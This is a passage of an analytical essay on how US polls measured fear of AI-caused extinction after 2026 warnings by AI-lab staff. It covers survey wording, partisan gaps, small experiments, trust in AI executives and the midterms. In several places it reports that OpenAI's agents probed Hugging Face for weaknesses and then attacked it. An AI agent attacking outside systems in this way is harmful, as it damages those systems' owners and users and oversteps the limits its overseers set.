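The warnings may have worked even if people's views about AI in daily life did not change. Someone could become much more afraid of extinction and still expect AI to be useful at work in the meantime.

Quinnipiac's question about human survival is closer to the subject of the warnings, but it was not among the questions Quinnipiac repeated in March from earlier surveys. The nearest comparison is from May 2023. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports that 54 percent then thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 percent thought it would help. People had to choose one of the two, whereas in 2026 they could say they were somewhat concerned and still expect AI to help on balance. The difference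 between 54 and 73 percent therefore does not mean that fear rose by 19 points.

The comparison for the *Politico* poll is also weak. Android Central reports that in autumn 2025, 53 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Calling an outcome "likely" is a stronger claim than calling it a "moderate risk", so the wording alone may explain the ten-point difference.

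The best evidence of a change is the 19-point rise that YouGov found among liberals. The last poll before the warnings was YouGov's in the spring, which found that 52 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of independents were concerned. If liberals were then about as concerned as Democrats, roughly ten points of their rise came before April and nine after. However, the poll included only 362 Democrats, so their figure could be off by six or seven points, and liberals may have been more worried than other Democrats. The nine-point rise also took place over the whole summer, which included the attack on Hugging Face.

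Democrats were also becoming more worried about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Common Dreams cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Resignations at Anthropic don't explain that increase, so part of the rise in fear of extinction may also come from a broader turn against an industry that many liberals associate with big business and the Trump administration.

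The size of the partisan gap depends on how strong an answer the pollster counts. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the *Politico* results by how people voted in 2024. Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17 percent thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. But 26 percent of Harris voters chose the next answer, a significant risk, compared with 17 percent of Trump voters. In the Ipsos poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, found a wider gap on AI's risks in general. Fifty-three percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called those risks very serious.

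Trump's dismissal of the warnings could explain why conservatives' concern did not rise, since people often take cues from politicians they support. But their concern did not fall either, and about 60 percent of his voters saw at least a moderate risk, so most of them evidently did not accept that the danger was a hoax.

### What experiments can add

An experiment can test more directly than a national poll whether a warning changes minds. Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard in March 2026 came close to being an experiment. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the average p(doom) rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

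Most people, 54 of the 89, gave an estimate in the same range afterwards, while 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among people who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

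Kestin and Soares also found that these groups had given similar estimates before the talk, regardless of how familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, the people who knew least tended to be the most worried. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, after hearing one speaker make the case once. They may have learned something important that the others already knew, or they may have lacked the knowledge to spot weak points in the argument. The survey cannot show which.

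The study has other limits. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and half of the roughly 180 people there are missing from the matched results. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody polled them again a month later, so the effect may have faded. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The results are good evidence that an hour of argument can change some newcomers' views, at least for a few minutes.

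Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract the public from the harms AI is already causing. In three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned some participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others to read about its immediate harms or its benefits. Random assignment gives much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants remained more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

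Hoes and Gilardi's result seriously weakens the claim that fear of extinction pushes out other worries. It agrees with research from the pandemic, in which a new worry did little to reduce old ones. Critics can still argue that warnings take up attention, since the study measured worry. A person can worry about both bias and extinction, but a Senate committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI cannot also spend it on hiring software.

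Neither study reproduces what happened in September. Participants in an experiment see the message researchers give them, while a person on X may, within a minute, see Coxon's thread, a joke about it and a post calling it a hoax. Many people had also already heard the basic idea. In July 2023, 70 percent of US voters in a YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to Kestin and Soares. The people most likely to change their minds would have been those who had not come across the subject before.

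### Distrusted people with a believable warning

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Three percent trusted them a lot. The warnings alone did not cause this distrust. In March, 47 percent had said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37 percent a year earlier, while 5 percent said they did.

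About half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. If the *Politico* and Quinnipiac polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans distrusted AI leaders but thought their warnings were sincere.

People can distrust AI companies and still take their warnings seriously, because a company that warns about its own product seems to be hurting its business. VandeHei and Allen expect such warnings to also make people ask why companies that fear AI are racing to build it. Distrust can then strengthen a warning's political effect, because people who believe the danger is real but doubt the companies will want outsiders to check their work. This would explain why Quinnipiac found such broad support for independent standards.

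Only a minority of the public therefore accepts the interest explanation, at least as an account of what executives believe. Pollsters did not ask whether a sincere warning could also help a company, and many people might have agreed that it could.

Coxon, who had little power and had given up shares to leave, was easier to believe than an executive who gave the same warning and kept their job. But the audience should also consider how they came to hear of him. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people, so at least one would probably be frightened enough to resign even if the danger were small. Employees who think everything is fine keep working and don't attract the 142 million views that he did. Senior colleagues such as Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him, which was more informative than the resignation itself, although they too had chosen to speak.

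Researchers could measure the effect of the messenger by giving the same paragraph to several random groups and attributing it to a different person in each, such as a chief executive, a departing employee, a university professor or a senator from either party. If Republicans became more concerned when the paragraph was attributed to Cruz than to Murphy, this would support the idea that party leaders shaped the response in September.

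### The November midterms

The congressional elections of 3 November were the first national vote after the warnings. *Politico* had seen its September results as a sign of an "emerging tech-skeptical realignment" in American politics, as quoted by Common Dreams. Those results show that many voters in both parties had doubts about AI, but not that they would choose a candidate because of it.

How much AI mattered to voters in November is still uncertain. The clearest measure is from before the warnings, when The Argument found that 6 percent of registered voters put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 percent both did so and thought extinction likely. Even if the events of the summer and autumn tripled both figures, which would be a remarkable change in five months, AI would have been a top issue for 18 percent of voters, and only 6 percent of voters would have both considered it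 a top issue and thought extinction likely.

Even those voters would not all have had an obvious party to support. Democrats were more united in demanding tighter control, and Trump rejected the idea that AI threatened humanity. But worried voters in Texas had heard Cruz call for guardrails, and Bannon's followers had seen him appear beside Sanders. Votes also depend on opinions about prices, immigration and the president, so a victory for candidates who warned about AI would not show that the warnings had caused it. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people which issues had decided their vote, then compare their answers with answers to the same question from before September.

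AI could also have influenced voters through more immediate harms. In The Argument's survey, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two already most exposed to AI. People seem more willing to accept drastic measures where they can see AI's effects. A candidate who talked about a data center or a closed call center may have reached more voters than one who talked about extinction.

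### Separating the warnings from the incidents

Polls alone cannot show how much of the autumn's concern came from the warnings and how much from the events behind them. YouGov's last reading before September was five months old when Coxon resigned. In those months OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the labs' staff published their letter and AI became much more capable. A rise between April and mid-September could reflect any of these.

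Shorter gaps between polls would make it easier to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents, but the incidents kept making news after the warnings began. On 16 September, the day *Politico* published its poll and CBS began its interviews, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Quinnipiac began its interviews a week later. Respondents to the CBS and Quinnipiac polls may have been reacting to Coxon, to the new report or to both.

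The effects of the warning and the incident may also have depended on each other. Suppose that 45 percent of people would be concerned about extinction without hearing of either. Hearing only about the incident raises this to 47 percent, because it sounds like an ordinary hack. Hearing only the warning also raises it to 47 percent, because it sounds like speculation. Hearing both raises it to 55 percent, because each makes the other more convincing. The warning then adds two percentage points for people who have not heard of the incident and eight for people who have, so no single number would describe its effect, even with perfect data.

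An experiment could estimate all four figures by randomly giving people an account of the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's warning, both or neither. Participants would have to know little about either, and fewer such people remained by late September. Researchers could look for them in countries where the story received less coverage. Britain would be a poor choice because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* was already describing the public's response there in the week of the warnings.
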